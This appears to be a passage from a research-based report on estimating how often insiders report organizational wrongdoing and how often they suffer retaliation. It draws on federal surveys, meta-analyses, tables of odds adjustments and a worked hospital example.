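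The organization's dependence on the wrongdoing also matters. A hospital doesn't benefit when a nurse steals drugs, but if a complaint is about a billing practice that brings in a fifth of its income, managers have a strong reason to find the practice acceptable and to get rid of the person who complained. Dependence therefore increases both futility and fear, and an estimator who treats the two as unrelated will be too optimistic about the wrongs an organization relies on most.

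Near and Miceli's theory concerns what makes reports succeed, but the 2010 federal survey gives some idea of what employees expect from different recipients. The board asked whether various bodies would take allegations seriously and whether they would keep a whistleblower's identity secret. For inspectors general, the Office of Special Counsel, OSHA and GAO, between 69 and 81 percent of respondents expected each. For Congress and the news media, no figure exceeded 55 percent, and only 23 percent trusted the media to protect a source's name. These low expectations may partly explain why so few observers go to either, though federal employees may also think better of their own colleagues than of outsiders.

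### What internal reports reveal

The number of internal reports at a company is another sign of what its employees expect, though a low number can mean either that there is little wrongdoing or that employees are afraid to report it. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* adds a third possibility, that employees think managers will ignore them.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, along with how managers reviewed them and how long the reviews took. The data came from a company that runs reporting systems for other firms. According to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research center in Norway, firms with more reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. Stubben and Welch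 (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, concluded that more reports do not necessarily indicate more problems, but reflect management's effort to deal with problems early.

Two explanations fit the association between more reports and fewer lawsuits. Reports may let managers fix problems before anyone sues, or well-run companies may both attract reports and avoid lawsuits, with the reports themselves making little difference. Either way, frequent reports suggest that employees expect a response. Few reports are more ambiguous, but Stubben and Welch's result makes it less likely that employees have nothing to report. At the average rate that Odri and colleagues cite, a firm of 2,000 people would receive about 70 reports a year. If it received five, an estimator should look for signs that employees are afraid to report or think it is futile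 before assuming that they are unusually honest.

### Weighing futility against fear

A simple model helps to combine the two expectations. Suppose an insider reports only if

*q* × *B* + *D* > *r* × *C*

Here *q* is the chance, as she sees it, that the report will stop the wrongdoing, and *B* is how much she cares about stopping it. *D* is how much she values having done her duty, even if the report fails. Counting against reporting, *r* is the chance that she will suffer retaliation and *C* is how much that would harm her.

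A modest cut in the risk will change few minds if *q* is near zero, because only a sense of duty then remains on the left side. A modest rise in *q* will also change few minds if *C* is the end of a career. Improvements change the most minds when the two sides are nearly equal. This would explain why OSHA's press releases had more effect in highly unionized states. It also explains why neither futility nor fear matters more in every case.

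The starting rate already includes a normal amount of discouragement and fear, because federal observers often felt both. An estimator should therefore adjust only for how the case differs from a federal agency. The most useful evidence is what happened the last time someone reported a comparable wrong, and what happened to that person. Staff who watched managers fix a problem and keep the reporter in her job have reason to expect a better outcome than average. If nobody can remember a report, the estimator can use Near and Miceli's factors instead, especially whether the recipient of a report can overrule the wrongdoer and how much the organization depends on the wrongdoing.

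For reports to anyone able to act, the best available estimate comes from Oelrich's study, where each extra point of fear was associated with about a third lower odds of reporting. His fear scale also covered worry about a superficial investigation, so a single multiplier covers both expectations. The ranges below extend to 1.0 (no adjustment) because people may misremember how afraid they were. When one expectation is better than usual and the other is worse, the adjustment should probably be based on the worse one, according to the model.

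| What insiders expect, compared with federal employees | Starting rate | Multiply the odds by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action more likely and punishment less likely | 52% (anyone able to act) | 1.0 to 1.5 | 52–62% |
| Either expectation clearly worse | 52% (anyone able to act) | 0.67 to 1.0 | 42–52% |
| No risk of losing a job | 1.8–6.2% (outside bodies) | 1.0 to 1.4 | 1.8–8.5% |
| Outside body recently publicized action on a similar wrong | 1.8–6.2% (outside bodies) | 1.0 to 1.15 | 1.8–7.1% |

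For outside bodies, the 1.4 multiplier represents removing the threat of dismissal entirely, while the 1.15 represents one press release about somebody else's workplace, so the difference does not show that fear deters people more than futility does. Both multipliers come from complaints to regulators that handle safety or similar cases every day, so they apply less well to a newspaper or to a regulator with no record of acting on insiders' reports.

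## Adjusting for leaders, colleagues and loyalty

Insiders learn what is likely to happen if they report wrongdoing largely by watching the people around them. Employees come to share a sense of what leaders and colleagues encourage, tolerate and punish, which researchers call the organizational climate. Colleagues also have a more direct effect on the decision to report, because the wrongdoer may be one of them, and an observer who would report a stranger may not want to report a friend.

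### Supervisors and coworkers

Mayer and colleagues ran three studies on whether ethical supervisors lead employees to report internally. They defined an ethical supervisor as one who sets a good example, talks about ethics and disciplines people who break the rules. In the first study, 197 newly hired salespeople rated their supervisors, their coworkers and their own willingness to report. Salespeople with more ethical supervisors were more willing to report if their coworkers were ethical (a slope of 0.38), but the relationship was not significant if their coworkers were not (0.12). The study measured only intentions to report. The employer sent out the survey in the newcomers' fifth week, which may explain why their average willingness was 6.3 out of 7.

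The second study is more useful because it covers what observers did. Of 33,756 employees at 16 manufacturing and technology firms, 6,554 had seen a breach of their company's ethical standards in the past year, and 51 percent of those had reported it to management or another appropriate person. That nearly matches the federal starting rate of 52 percent. The coefficients in the study's model imply roughly the following reporting rates, where "high" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below the average rating:

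| | Coworkers' ethics high | Coworkers' ethics low |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's ethics high | 70% | 46% |
| Supervisor's ethics low | 46% | 42% |

Having only an ethical supervisor, or only ethical coworkers, is therefore little better than having neither. But employees rated their supervisors and coworkers after they had reported or kept silent. Someone whose report went well would probably think better of the supervisor who handled it, so 70 percent may be too high.

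To test causation, Mayer and colleagues put 116 people into supposed online teams competing for $300. A message from the "leader" stressed either doing things the right way or winning. A "teammate" then announced that they had looked up material online, which the rules forbade, and three others either objected or congratulated them. When the experimenter later asked whether any issues had come up, 47 percent of participants mentioned the cheating. The leader's message had no detectable effect on its own. When the teammates objected, the ethical message multiplied the odds of reporting by about 3.2, but with so few participants the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to a tenfold increase. When the teammates approved of the cheating, the message made no significant difference.

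A boss can be supportive without being ethical. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's meta-analysis found that support from a supervisor correlated positively with the intention to report (0.28) but negatively with actual reporting (−0.12), perhaps because employees protect a boss who treats them well. Dungan and colleagues found no relation between satisfaction with leaders and actual reporting in the 2010 federal survey. Employees who thought their organization treated people fairly were more likely to report, with about 13 percent higher odds for each point on a five-point scale.

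Part of the effect of climate works through fear of retaliation. In the survey of 16 firms, adding this fear to the model cut the coefficient for supervisors from 0.28 to 0.20 and the one for coworkers from 0.31 to 0.18. An estimate that already adjusts for fear should therefore use the smaller coefficients. Fear also explained part of the combined effect of leader and teammates in the online teams, but futility explained none of it. The futility result is weak evidence about workplaces, since the participants would never see their teammates again.

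### Closeness to the wrongdoer

The 2005 meta-analysis also found, unexpectedly, that people were more willing to report wrongdoers who were close to them. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) suggests an explanation, which is that closeness can mean either friendship or similar rank, and these have opposite effects.

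A meta-analysis combined 22 experiments with 4,316 participants. In each one, researchers randomly assigned people to a close or a distant wrongdoer and measured their willingness to report. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. Feeling close to the wrongdoer lowered willingness to report (*d* = −0.46), and being near the wrongdoer in rank raised it (*d* = 0.34). Under a standard conversion to percentages, if 52 percent of observers would report a distant colleague, about 32 percent would report a close one. If 52 percent would report a peer, about 37 percent would report a superior.

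The effect of rank was consistent across seven experiments, although none asked managers about reporting subordinates. The effect of friendship varied widely. It was largest among cadets at the Philippine Military Academy (−1.34) and American students who read about a thief described as a relative or a fellow student (−1.17). It was much smaller in experiments with auditors and nurses, between −0.14 and −0.29, though one with Chinese software engineers gave −0.61. The average of −0.46 is therefore probably too large for most workplaces, especially since all 22 experiments measured intentions to report.

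Friendship within a team can also encourage reports. Bergemann and Aven (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, studied cohesion, or how far members of a group trust, like and help one another. Using the 2010 federal survey and their own experiment, they found that cohesion made people less likely to report a member of their group but more likely to report an outsider. They suggest that people protect the group's reputation when the wrongdoer is a member, and count on the group's support against retaliation when the wrongdoer is an outsider.

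By Dungan and colleagues' count, almost 99 percent of the wrongs in that survey occurred at least partly in the observer's own work group. The 52 percent starting rate therefore already includes the ordinary reluctance to report a workmate, and it needs lowering only if the observer and the wrongdoer are closer than workmates usually are.

### Fairness against loyalty

*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) proposed that an observer has to choose between the moral values of fairness, which favors reporting because the same rules should apply to everyone, and loyalty, which favors silence because one's own group comes first. On this view, an employee may keep quiet because she thinks it wrong to betray a colleague, rather than out of cowardice or indifference.

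Researchers first asked 83 people how much they valued fairness and loyalty, and how willing they would be to report seven offenses, from stealing a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. People who put fairness above loyalty were more willing to report (*r* = 0.28). In two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to write short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Those who argued for justice were more willing to report than those who argued for loyalty (*d* = 0.47 among 142 people and 0.36 among 151). The essays had the largest effect on willingness to report relatives and friends, and almost no effect on willingness to report strangers.

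People who have just argued for justice may want their next answers to look consistent. Waytz and colleagues tried to limit this in the second experiment by presenting the essay and the questions as separate studies, and the effect was somewhat smaller. Because everyone wrote in favor of either justice or loyalty, the experiments cannot show whether praising justice raised willingness to report or praising loyalty lowered it. In a further experiment, the same kind of prompting increased actual reports in an online marketplace, where people's careers were not at risk.

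Dungan, Young and Waytz later tested the idea on federal employees who had seen real wrongdoing. They measured loyalty by asking how much worries such as getting someone in trouble, harming the agency's reputation or seeming disloyal would affect a decision to report. Of 14 factors, loyalty was the strongest predictor of what employees said they would do about a future wrong, but it was a weaker predictor of what they had done. Each extra point on the four-point loyalty scale went with about 12 percent lower odds of having reported, enough to lower a reporting rate of 52 percent to 49 percent. Once the researchers accounted for how often the wrong happened and how much it cost, this relation was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

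The link between reporting and concern for people outside the organization held up better under the same check. Each extra point on the five-point scale of concern went with 32 percent higher odds of reporting, which would raise the probability from 52 to 59 percent. But reporting may have led people to describe themselves as more public-spirited afterwards. The trade-off between fairness and loyalty therefore seems to exist, but loyalty to colleagues has a much smaller effect on actual decisions than the experiments suggest.

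### Devotion to a mission

Loyalty to a cause can affect whistleblowing differently from loyalty to colleagues. The scale measuring concern for others included a statement about making "enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency". Employees who agreed with it also tended to value public service and to say they would stand up for other people's rights. Dungan and colleagues acknowledge that the statement could reflect either loyalty to the agency or commitment to a greater good. In this workforce, employees dedicated to the agency's purpose seem more likely to report wrongdoing.

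Experiments show a similar pattern. *Understanding the cognitive and affective underpinnings of whistleblowing* found that students who felt a stronger sense of oneness with their university, called identity fusion, were more likely to report, without prompting, a wrongdoer from their own group. Dungan and colleagues also describe a study in which reminding people of their loyalty to a group made them more willing to report unethical behavior.

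These findings mostly cover wrongs that insiders would see as harming the group. Most of the federal cases involved waste, which an employee devoted to an agency has good reason to resent. The findings may not apply to wrongs committed for the sake of the mission. An engineer who believes a new drug will save thousands of lives may see a falsified test as a regrettable shortcut and fear that exposing it would destroy the project.

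Researchers call such wrongs unethical pro-organizational behavior, meaning acts that break ethical standards but are meant to help the organization. *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees' Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour* (Harun and Mohd Taib, 2026) combined 20 results from 12 studies with 6,892 participants. Employees with unethical leaders committed more of these acts (*r* of about 0.28). The results varied widely between studies, and a statistical test suggested that journals may have published too few weak results.

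The meta-analysis measured employees' own misconduct, not their silence about other people's, so its correlation can't be used as a multiplier for reporting. It does suggest that a mission might produce silence when leaders who bend rules for the cause draw their staff into doing the same, which gives the staff something to hide. *Omertà in intragroup cheating (2023)* argues that people who have broken the rules themselves may hold back from reporting others. Harun and Mohd Taib also cite research in which employees who identify strongly with an organization justify unethical acts as necessary for its success. Those employees may never recognize a wrong, so an estimator should account for them at the recognition step instead of lowering the reporting rate.

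The most important factor is therefore whether insiders would see the wrongdoing as betraying the mission or serving it. Their view can change. A devoted employee who has excused several shortcuts may conclude that the leaders have abandoned the cause, and may then have a stronger motive to report than a colleague who never cared about it.

### Diffusion of responsibility

When several people know about a wrong, each may leave the reporting to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In an experiment by Darley and Latané, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students talking over an intercom heard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85 percent went for help before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 62 percent of those who believed one other person was listening and 31 percent of those who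 believed four others were.

Those figures can be used in the formula for the probability of at least one report. If two listeners each have a 62 percent chance of helping, and decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 86 percent. For five listeners at 31 percent each, it is 84 percent. The extra listeners do not make help more likely, because each one is less likely to help.

Workplace evidence for diffusion of responsibility is mixed. Hussain and colleagues' *The Voice Bystander Effect* (2019) found that employees felt less responsible for telling managers about a problem when they thought their colleagues also knew about it, but it studied ordinary problems and ideas, not wrongdoing. In the survey of audit directors by Miceli and colleagues, external reports were more likely when few others had seen the wrongdoing. But Miceli and Near's *Individual and Situational Correlates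 of Whistle-Blowing* (1988) found that federal employees who had observed wrongdoing were more likely to report it if they worked in larger groups, the opposite of what simple diffusion would predict. Larger groups may offer more allies or make it harder to identify who reported.

Some apparent diffusion of responsibility also comes from observers knowing that the matter has already been reported. Some silent observers in the Australian survey said that somebody else had reported it. If they were right, their silence did not keep the matter hidden.

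Reporting rates from surveys already reflect any diffusion of responsibility among the people surveyed, so lowering the rate for each insider would count that effect twice. It is better to adjust the number of insiders. If twenty people know about a wrong, an estimator can calculate the chance of at least one report with all twenty, then with five, and treat the results as a range. If each has a 5 percent chance of reporting, the range is 23 to 64 percent.

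### The adjustment

For reports to anyone able to act, the ranges below have 1.0 as one endpoint because most of the evidence comes from intentions or from ratings people made afterwards. The climate rows use coefficients adjusted for fear.

| Feature of the case | Multiply the odds by | 52% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and coworkers both clearly ethical | 1.0 to 1.7 | 52–65% |
| Supervisor or coworkers clearly unethical | 0.8 to 1.0 | 46–52% |
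| Wrongdoer a close friend | 0.6 to 1.0 | 39–52% |
| Wrongdoer a superior | 0.7 to 1.0 | 43–52% |
| Devoted insiders, wrong betrays the mission | 1.0 to 1.3 | 52–58% |
| Devoted insiders, wrong serves the mission | 0.9 to 1.0 | 49–52% |

The figure of 0.7 for wrongdoing by a superior is milder than the experiments imply, because the starting rate already includes many such cases. The figure of 0.9 for a wrong that serves the mission is taken from the federal result for loyalty, the nearest available number, and could easily be too mild for a very committed group.

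Several rows can describe the same fact. If a project's director tells a devoted team to backdate safety tests, three rows apply, because the supervisor is unethical, the wrongdoer is a superior and the wrong serves the mission. Using only the row with the strongest effect, which gives a reporting rate of 43 to 52 percent, is easier to defend than multiplying the three lowest figures. Multiplying them would lower the rate to about 35 percent, but much of the drop would come from counting the director's conduct twice.

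Estimates of how often employees report to outside bodies need no adjustment for climate. In Dungan and colleagues' analysis, employees who thought their organization unfair reported less often, but those who did report were more likely to go outside, and the two effects nearly cancel. About 11.7 percent of observers reported outside, counting union representatives as outsiders, and a one-point drop in perceived fairness would raise that to about 12.5 percent.

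## Estimating the risk of retaliation

Once someone has made a report, retaliation still depends on whether others in the organization learn who made it and whether anyone punishes that person. Published rates of retaliation range from under 10 percent to over 80 percent. Much of that variation arises because studies calculate the rate among different groups of people, so anyone estimating the risk should choose one group before comparing rates.

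### Counting the right people

The Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey measured how often people who disclose wrongdoing are identified and how often those identified face reprisal. Of every 1,000 federal employees who told someone about wrongdoing, 425 were identified. About 154 of those 425 (36.2 percent) said that management had threatened them with a reprisal or carried one out in the past 12 months. About 187 said nothing had happened to them, and about 30 said their managers had given them credit.

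Those 154 people are 15 percent of all reporters, assuming that no unidentified reporter suffered retaliation. The Merit Systems Protection Board made the same assumption in 1984, reasoning that anonymous reporters who suffered reprisals must have been identified. The assumption fails if a manager suspects three people and mistreats all of them, including the unidentified reporter.

The 1,000 also include people who told only relatives, friends or coworkers, and few of them can have been at much risk. If their share was the same as in 1992, they numbered about 194. Leaving them out raises the rate to about 19 percent, if none of them suffered a reprisal.

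The estimate also depends on how the question is worded. The board also asked identified reporters what had happened to them as a result, and 21.6 percent marked an actual reprisal and 13.3 percent a threat. Even if nobody marked both, the total is 34.9 percent, slightly below the 36.2 percent who said yes to the general question. The better estimate of the risk of an actual reprisal is 21.6 percent of identified reporters, or about 92 of the 1,000.

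The same calculation for all four federal surveys gives this:

| Survey | Reporters whom others identified | Identified reporters who met reprisal or threats | The same people as a share of all reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 76% | 20% | 15% |
| 1983 | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| 1992 | 53% | 37% | 20% |
| 2010 | 43% | 36% | 15% |

Between 1980 and 2010, the retaliation rate nearly doubled among identified reporters, but the rate among all reporters was the same at the end as at the start because a smaller share of them were identified. The last column somewhat understates the risk in the later surveys, since only they counted telling a friend as reporting. If the 2010 figure is taken as 19 percent, the risk to reporters as a whole rose slightly.

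The board's tables on reprisal do not separate people who reported externally. At the 2010 rates, between 28 and 95 of the 1,000 reporters told an outside body. If they were identified and punished at the same rate as other reporters, between 4 and 15 of them, or 15 percent, met a reprisal or threat. If all of them were identified, the number is between 10 and 34, or 36 percent. The 82 percent rate among named whistleblowers in corporate frauds is a rough upper limit, since it comes from cases that had reached the courts or the press. An external reporter's risk could therefore be between 15 and 82 percent, depending heavily on whether the reporter is identified.

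People who report anonymously and are later identified may be more likely to face retaliation than those who report openly, according to *Whistle-blowers face retaliation*, a summary of a survey of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct. One possible reason is that managers resent the concealment. Another is that people often choose anonymity because they already have reason to expect retaliation.

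### What retaliation consists of

The board asked people who had experienced a reprisal or threat in 2010 what form it took. They could choose more than one, and the table includes only reprisals they said had happened, not threats.

| Form | Share of those who met reprisal or threats | Out of 1,000 reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Shunning by coworkers or managers | 63.5% | 98 |
| Verbal harassment or intimidation | 54.3% | 84 |
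| Poor performance appraisal | 50.3% | 77 |
| Denial of an award | 46.8% | 72 |
| Less desirable or less important duties | 45.9% | 71 |
| Denial of promotion | 38.9% | 60 |
| Transfer to a different job with less desirable duties | 29.1% | 45 |
| Demotion | 14.8% | 23 |
| Suspension | 14.7% | 23 |
| Dismissal | 8.9% | 14 |

Most of the common forms of retaliation need little paperwork or depend on a manager's judgment, which makes them easy to explain away. One employee in the 1992 survey described a lower appraisal from a manager who avoided anything drastic because others were watching her. Edirisinghe and colleagues (2025) list similar treatment, including ostracism, bullying and dismissal, in their review of research on what follows a disclosure.

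The board called the dismissal figure odd. It had drawn its sample from records of government employees, so someone whom an agency had fired could answer only after being reinstated or newly appointed. Yet the share who reported being dismissed rose from 0.7 percent in 1992 to 8.9 percent in 2010. The 2010 figure represents about 36 people, some of whom may have marked "fired" for a dismissal that their agency had proposed and later dropped. The sample also excludes everyone who lost a job and stayed out of government. The figure could therefore be too high or too low, and it is not a reliable estimate of the risk of losing a job.

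Trends in the other forms are almost as uncertain. The board saw a shift toward formal reprisals in 1983, away from them in 1992 and back toward them in 2010. Only 55 people described a reprisal in 1983, so a few people could move any percentage by several points. Even with roughly 400 people in 2010, the margin of error is about five points either way.

### Rates in other surveys

The Australian study *Whistling While They Work* found that about 22 percent of public servants who reported wrongdoing outside their role said managers or colleagues had treated them badly. This is a share of all such reporters, identified or not, so the comparable American figure is the federal 15 to 19 percent. "Treated badly" is also broader than reprisal by management, and allowing for that, the Australian and American results are close.

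Norwegian surveys put the share of whistleblowers who faced sanctions at around one in eight in 2010 and closer to one in four by the end of that decade. The share rose while Norwegian law gave employees a right to report, a protection one would expect to keep it low.

Estimates from American business surveys vary the most. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative put the share of reporters who experienced retaliation at roughly one in five in 2013, 44 percent in 2017 and 79 percent in 2020. Managers' behavior is unlikely to have changed that much in seven years, so a good part of the rise probably comes from changes in what counted as retaliation or in who answered. An estimator who needs a business rate should still start from the federal rate and treat the 2020 figure as a sign that broad questions produce high answers.

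Another high figure comes from *Raising Voice, Risking Retaliation* (Cortina and Magley, 2003), which surveyed 1,167 public-sector employees about rude or abusive treatment at work and what happened when the targets spoke up. A US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission task force later summarized the study as finding that 75 percent of those who spoke out faced some form of retaliation. The figure is a better guide to the risk of reporting harassment than of reporting fraud, because these people were complaining about their own treatment, often to or about someone they still worked with, and the count included social slights as well as harm to their jobs.

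At the low end, about 8 percent of the 490 internal auditors said they had suffered retaliation, compared with 15 percent of federal employees who reported wrongdoing. This suggests that auditors face a lower risk, and it is some evidence that a duty to report gives protection. But the auditors judged their own treatment, and any who had already lost their jobs may have been hard to reach.

Near and Miceli (1996) asked in *Whistle-Blowing* whether most whistleblowers suffer retaliation, as popular accounts suggest. Most did not in the federal, Australian and Norwegian surveys, but most did in studies of personal mistreatment, studies of famous frauds and the most recent business surveys.

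### What makes retaliation more likely

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran concluded that context predicts retaliation better than personal traits do, so it makes sense to start with the people around the reporter. *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* (Rehg, Miceli and colleagues, 2008) studied military and civilian staff at a large US base. According to INFORMS, which publishes the journal, 3,288 of the base's 9,900 employees responded, and 37 percent of those, or about 1,200 people, had seen wrongdoing in the past year. The researchers modeled how severe the retaliation was, so their results show which circumstances go with worse treatment but cannot be turned directly into a probability of retaliation.

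Lack of support from others is the most consistent predictor of retaliation. At the base, both men and women who lacked it suffered more retaliation. *Retaliation Against Whistle Blowers* (Near and Miceli, 1986) used the 1980 federal survey and found more retaliation against reporters whose supervisors and managers did not back them. Parmerlee and colleagues likewise found that people who had filed discrimination complaints fared worse when their cases lacked public support. All three studies relied on the reporters' own accounts. Someone whose boss has taken away her duties will naturally say that the boss did not support her, so part of the link probably comes from measuring the same event twice. Anyone estimating the risk can avoid this problem by looking for support that existed before any retaliation, such as a manager who has already put a concern in writing.

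The reporter's power has a less certain effect. At the base, men with little power suffered more, but rank did not protect women. Parmerlee and colleagues found more retaliation against complainants whom the organization valued. These results are compatible if power has two effects. An organization hurts itself by punishing an employee it needs, but an accusation from a respected employee is also more dangerous to it. The second effect may be stronger when the case is already before an outside agency, as the discrimination complaints were. Power relative to the wrongdoer may matter as well. Cortina and Magley found that how people suffered depended on both parties' positions, and that low-ranking employees who challenged powerful ones were particularly exposed.

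Serious wrongs bring more retaliation, as Near and Miceli found in the federal data and Rehg and colleagues found among women at the base. Those women also faced more retaliation when the wrong affected them directly. If seriousness raises both reporting and retaliation, insiders are most likely to face retaliation in the same cases where they are most likely to speak up, so an estimator should not assume that the seriousness of a wrong will protect the person who reports it.

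The evidence that retaliation is more likely when an organization depends on the wrongdoing is mostly indirect. Sumanth, Mayer and Kay (2011) write in *Why good guys finish last* that whistleblowers often suffer at the hands of those who stand to benefit from the wrongdoing. This is a sound reason to raise the estimated risk, but nobody has measured by how much.

The evidence conflicts on whether gender affects retaliation. At the base, being female was correlated with perceived retaliation. In the board's far larger survey, reported in 2011, gender, age and salary did not appear to influence the consequences described by reporters whose identity was known, though the board warned that the numbers were small. The base may have been unusual, since a third of its staff were on active military duty. The wrongs there also included sexual harassment, which the person reporting has often suffered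 herself, and differences in what men and women report can look like differences in how organizations treat them.

Whistleblower Network News' *Research points to gender disparities in whistleblower retaliation* describes research by Kundro and Rothbard in which the objector was named either "Kate" or "Kevin". When the objector presented the complaint as concern for the company's interest, retaliation against women and against people of average power fell to the point where neither gender nor power made a difference. This gives women a reason to word their reports that way. The safest course when estimating risk is to make no adjustment for gender and not to lower a woman's estimate because of her rank.

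### External reports and the direction of cause

Near and Miceli also found that federal employees who used external channels suffered more retaliation, and several later studies have found the same association. Dworkin and Baucus compared 33 cases of wrongful dismissal in 1998 and found that external reporters had faced more extensive retaliation than internal ones. This association could arise even if no manager punishes people for exposing them to a regulator, though that is the obvious explanation.

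Most people who report wrongdoing outside their organization have already reported it inside. In Management Issues' *Understanding whistle-blowers*, Near says that most whistleblowers start with the hierarchy and that 80 percent of them stop there. Suppose 1,000 employees report internally, managers punish 150 of them, and 40 percent of the punished then go to a regulator, compared with 16.5 percent of the rest. That sends 60 punished and 140 unpunished employees outside, or 20 percent of the total, as in Near's account. Of these 200 external reporters, 30 percent have suffered retaliation, compared with 11 percent of the 800 who stayed inside. A survey would find that external reporters were nearly three times as likely to have suffered retaliation, even though all of it happened before they went outside.

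Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. At the military base, retaliation was associated with women's decisions to blow the whistle again through external channels, but not with men's. Miceli and Near (1985), in *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, linked external reporting to threats of retaliation and to the organization's dependence on the wrongdoing. Their data came from the same 1980 federal survey as the 1986 finding, so the same responses have supported both explanations.

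The study by Rehg and colleagues doesn't settle whether retaliation leads employees to report outside the organization. It used structural equation modeling, in which researchers assume which variables affect which and then estimate the strength of each effect, so a good fit doesn't prove that the assumed directions are right. Reporting "again" does imply an earlier report, but employees described the whole sequence in one questionnaire. And if retaliation generally drove people to report outside the organization, it should have done so among men too.

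Another possibility is that a company's dependence on the wrongdoing leads to both external reporting and retaliation. If a company earns much of its income from an illegal practice, an internal complaint is likely to fail, which sends the reporter to a regulator, and managers have a strong motive to punish her whichever channel she used. Any difference in retaliation between external and internal reporters would then mostly reflect the kind of wrongdoing they reported, not the channel they used.

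Surveys could resolve much of this uncertainty by asking employees when each event happened and counting only the retaliation that followed the external report, since earlier punishment cannot have resulted from it. The large surveys described here have not published such a count. Until one does, it is reasonable to believe that external reporting adds some risk, because it makes the accusation harder to contain and often puts the employee's name in a file that others can see. But it would be a mistake to attribute to external reporting the whole gap in retaliation between employees who report internally and those who report externally.

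This affects advice as well as estimates. An employee whose managers demoted her for an internal complaint has already suffered much of the harm that surveys find among external reporters, so calling a regulator may add little risk for her. The same call could expose an employee whom nobody suspects.

### Perceived and provable retaliation

All of these rates measure what reporters believe happened to them. The board gave four possible explanations for the rate it found. Employees may have made reports that the law doesn't protect, or counted treatment that the law doesn't treat as a personnel action. Managers may have had legitimate reasons for a decision but explained them badly, so the employee assumed it was retaliation. Or agencies may have retaliated as the law defines it.

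The board didn't estimate the size of each, but its figures on the forms of reprisal set an upper limit on one of them. Half of those who met a reprisal or threat said they had received a poor appraisal, which is a personnel action, so at most half of the perceived cases fall outside the law simply because the treatment was too informal. Other evidence also suggests that retaliation is more than a misunderstanding. When the board asked inspectors general what they would advise someone they cared deeply about who was thinking of making a disclosure to an inspector general's office, many said they would encourage it, but most added a warning about the possible consequences, especially retaliation.

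Whistleblowers can also underestimate the retaliation they face. If a manager denies an employee a promotion because she reported wrongdoing, and she never knew the position was open, a survey of perceived retaliation will not record it.

PEER's *Caught Between Conscience and Career* (2021), a guide for public employees, explains that to win a case, a federal employee must prove a protected disclosure, a personnel action and, separately, management's knowledge of the disclosure. Employees usually do this with the knowledge/timing test, by showing that the official knew of the disclosure and acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to connect the two. Anonymous reporters will struggle to show that the official knew, and a careful manager can defeat the timing part by waiting, or by building a file of late arrivals and missed deadlines that would support the same decision anyway.

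Few people who perceive reprisal bring a formal case. In 2010, 26.4 percent of those who perceived a reprisal or threat took no action, 9.2 percent complained to the Office of Special Counsel and 4.0 percent filed with the Merit Systems Protection Board. For every 1,000 people who reported wrongdoing, about 154 perceived reprisal, 14 went to the Special Counsel and six went to the board. Those who complained in 1992, through any channel, seldom benefited. The board found that 45 percent said complaining got them into more trouble, 44 percent said it made no difference and 9 percent had the reprisal withdrawn. About a quarter were still waiting for a decision, so the final results may have been somewhat better.

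The perceived rate is the right one for predicting how much the reporter will suffer and how her coworkers will react, since they will judge by what they see happen to her. Predicting compensation requires the provable rate, which is certainly much lower. The number of formal cases can't measure that rate, because most people with a grievance never file a case.

### A procedure for one case

Suppose a hospital technician is considering telling a state regulator that her department backdates sterilization records. Six people handle the records, and her supervisor ordered the backdating. One could estimate her risk of retaliation over the next year as follows.

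1. Estimate the chance that others will identify her. The federal average of 43 percent is the starting point for a large workplace where many people know the facts. With six possible sources, 80 to 100 percent is more realistic.
2. Multiply by the rate among identified reporters, which is 36 percent for a reprisal or threat and 22 percent for a reprisal that somebody carries out. For the technician, the first of these gives 29 to 36 percent.
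3. Adjust for support, seriousness and the organization's dependence on the wrong. No study supplies a multiplier, so the range has to come from judgment. Rates among identified reporters in the four federal surveys differ by a factor of about 2.3 in odds, and doubling or halving the odds is a sensible limit for one case. Her supervisor is the wrongdoer and the wrong is grave, so the odds should go up. Doubling them turns 36 percent into 53 percent and gives an overall range of 29 to 53 percent.
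4. Find out what has already happened. If she complained internally last month and her supervisor has since changed her shifts, retaliation has begun, and the useful question is how much a call to the regulator would add. If nobody knows of her concern, the call carries the whole risk.
5. Divide the result by form. About half of those who meet a reprisal or threat receive a poor appraisal, so her risk of one is roughly 15 to 27 percent. The chance of dismissal needs evidence that includes people who have left their jobs.
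6. If the question is whether she could win redress, count only the treatment that the law covering her workplace recognizes, and ask whether she could show that her supervisor knew. A state or private hospital falls outside the federal rules, so the first thing to check is which statute applies.

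## Estimating the lasting cost to careers, income and health

The federal surveys asked about reprisals in the past 12 months, but an employee thinking of reporting also needs to know whether she is likely to have a job, a steady income and good health several years later.

*What Happens After Whistleblowing* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies. In the short term, whistleblowers tended to face criticism, bad appraisals and reassignment. Job loss, depression and self-doubt usually came later, and one person still felt anxious about a dismissal seven years earlier. Good outcomes, such as an apology or reinstatement, were rarer and also came late.

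The evidence for this sequence is mostly people's recollections, because 30 of the 34 studies collected data only once. Of the other four, one examined companies and another compared the 1980 and 1983 federal surveys, which drew separate samples. The reviewers also excluded 656 of 1,077 papers because their journals were not on an Australian list of business journals, so the review may leave out health research.

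### Careers

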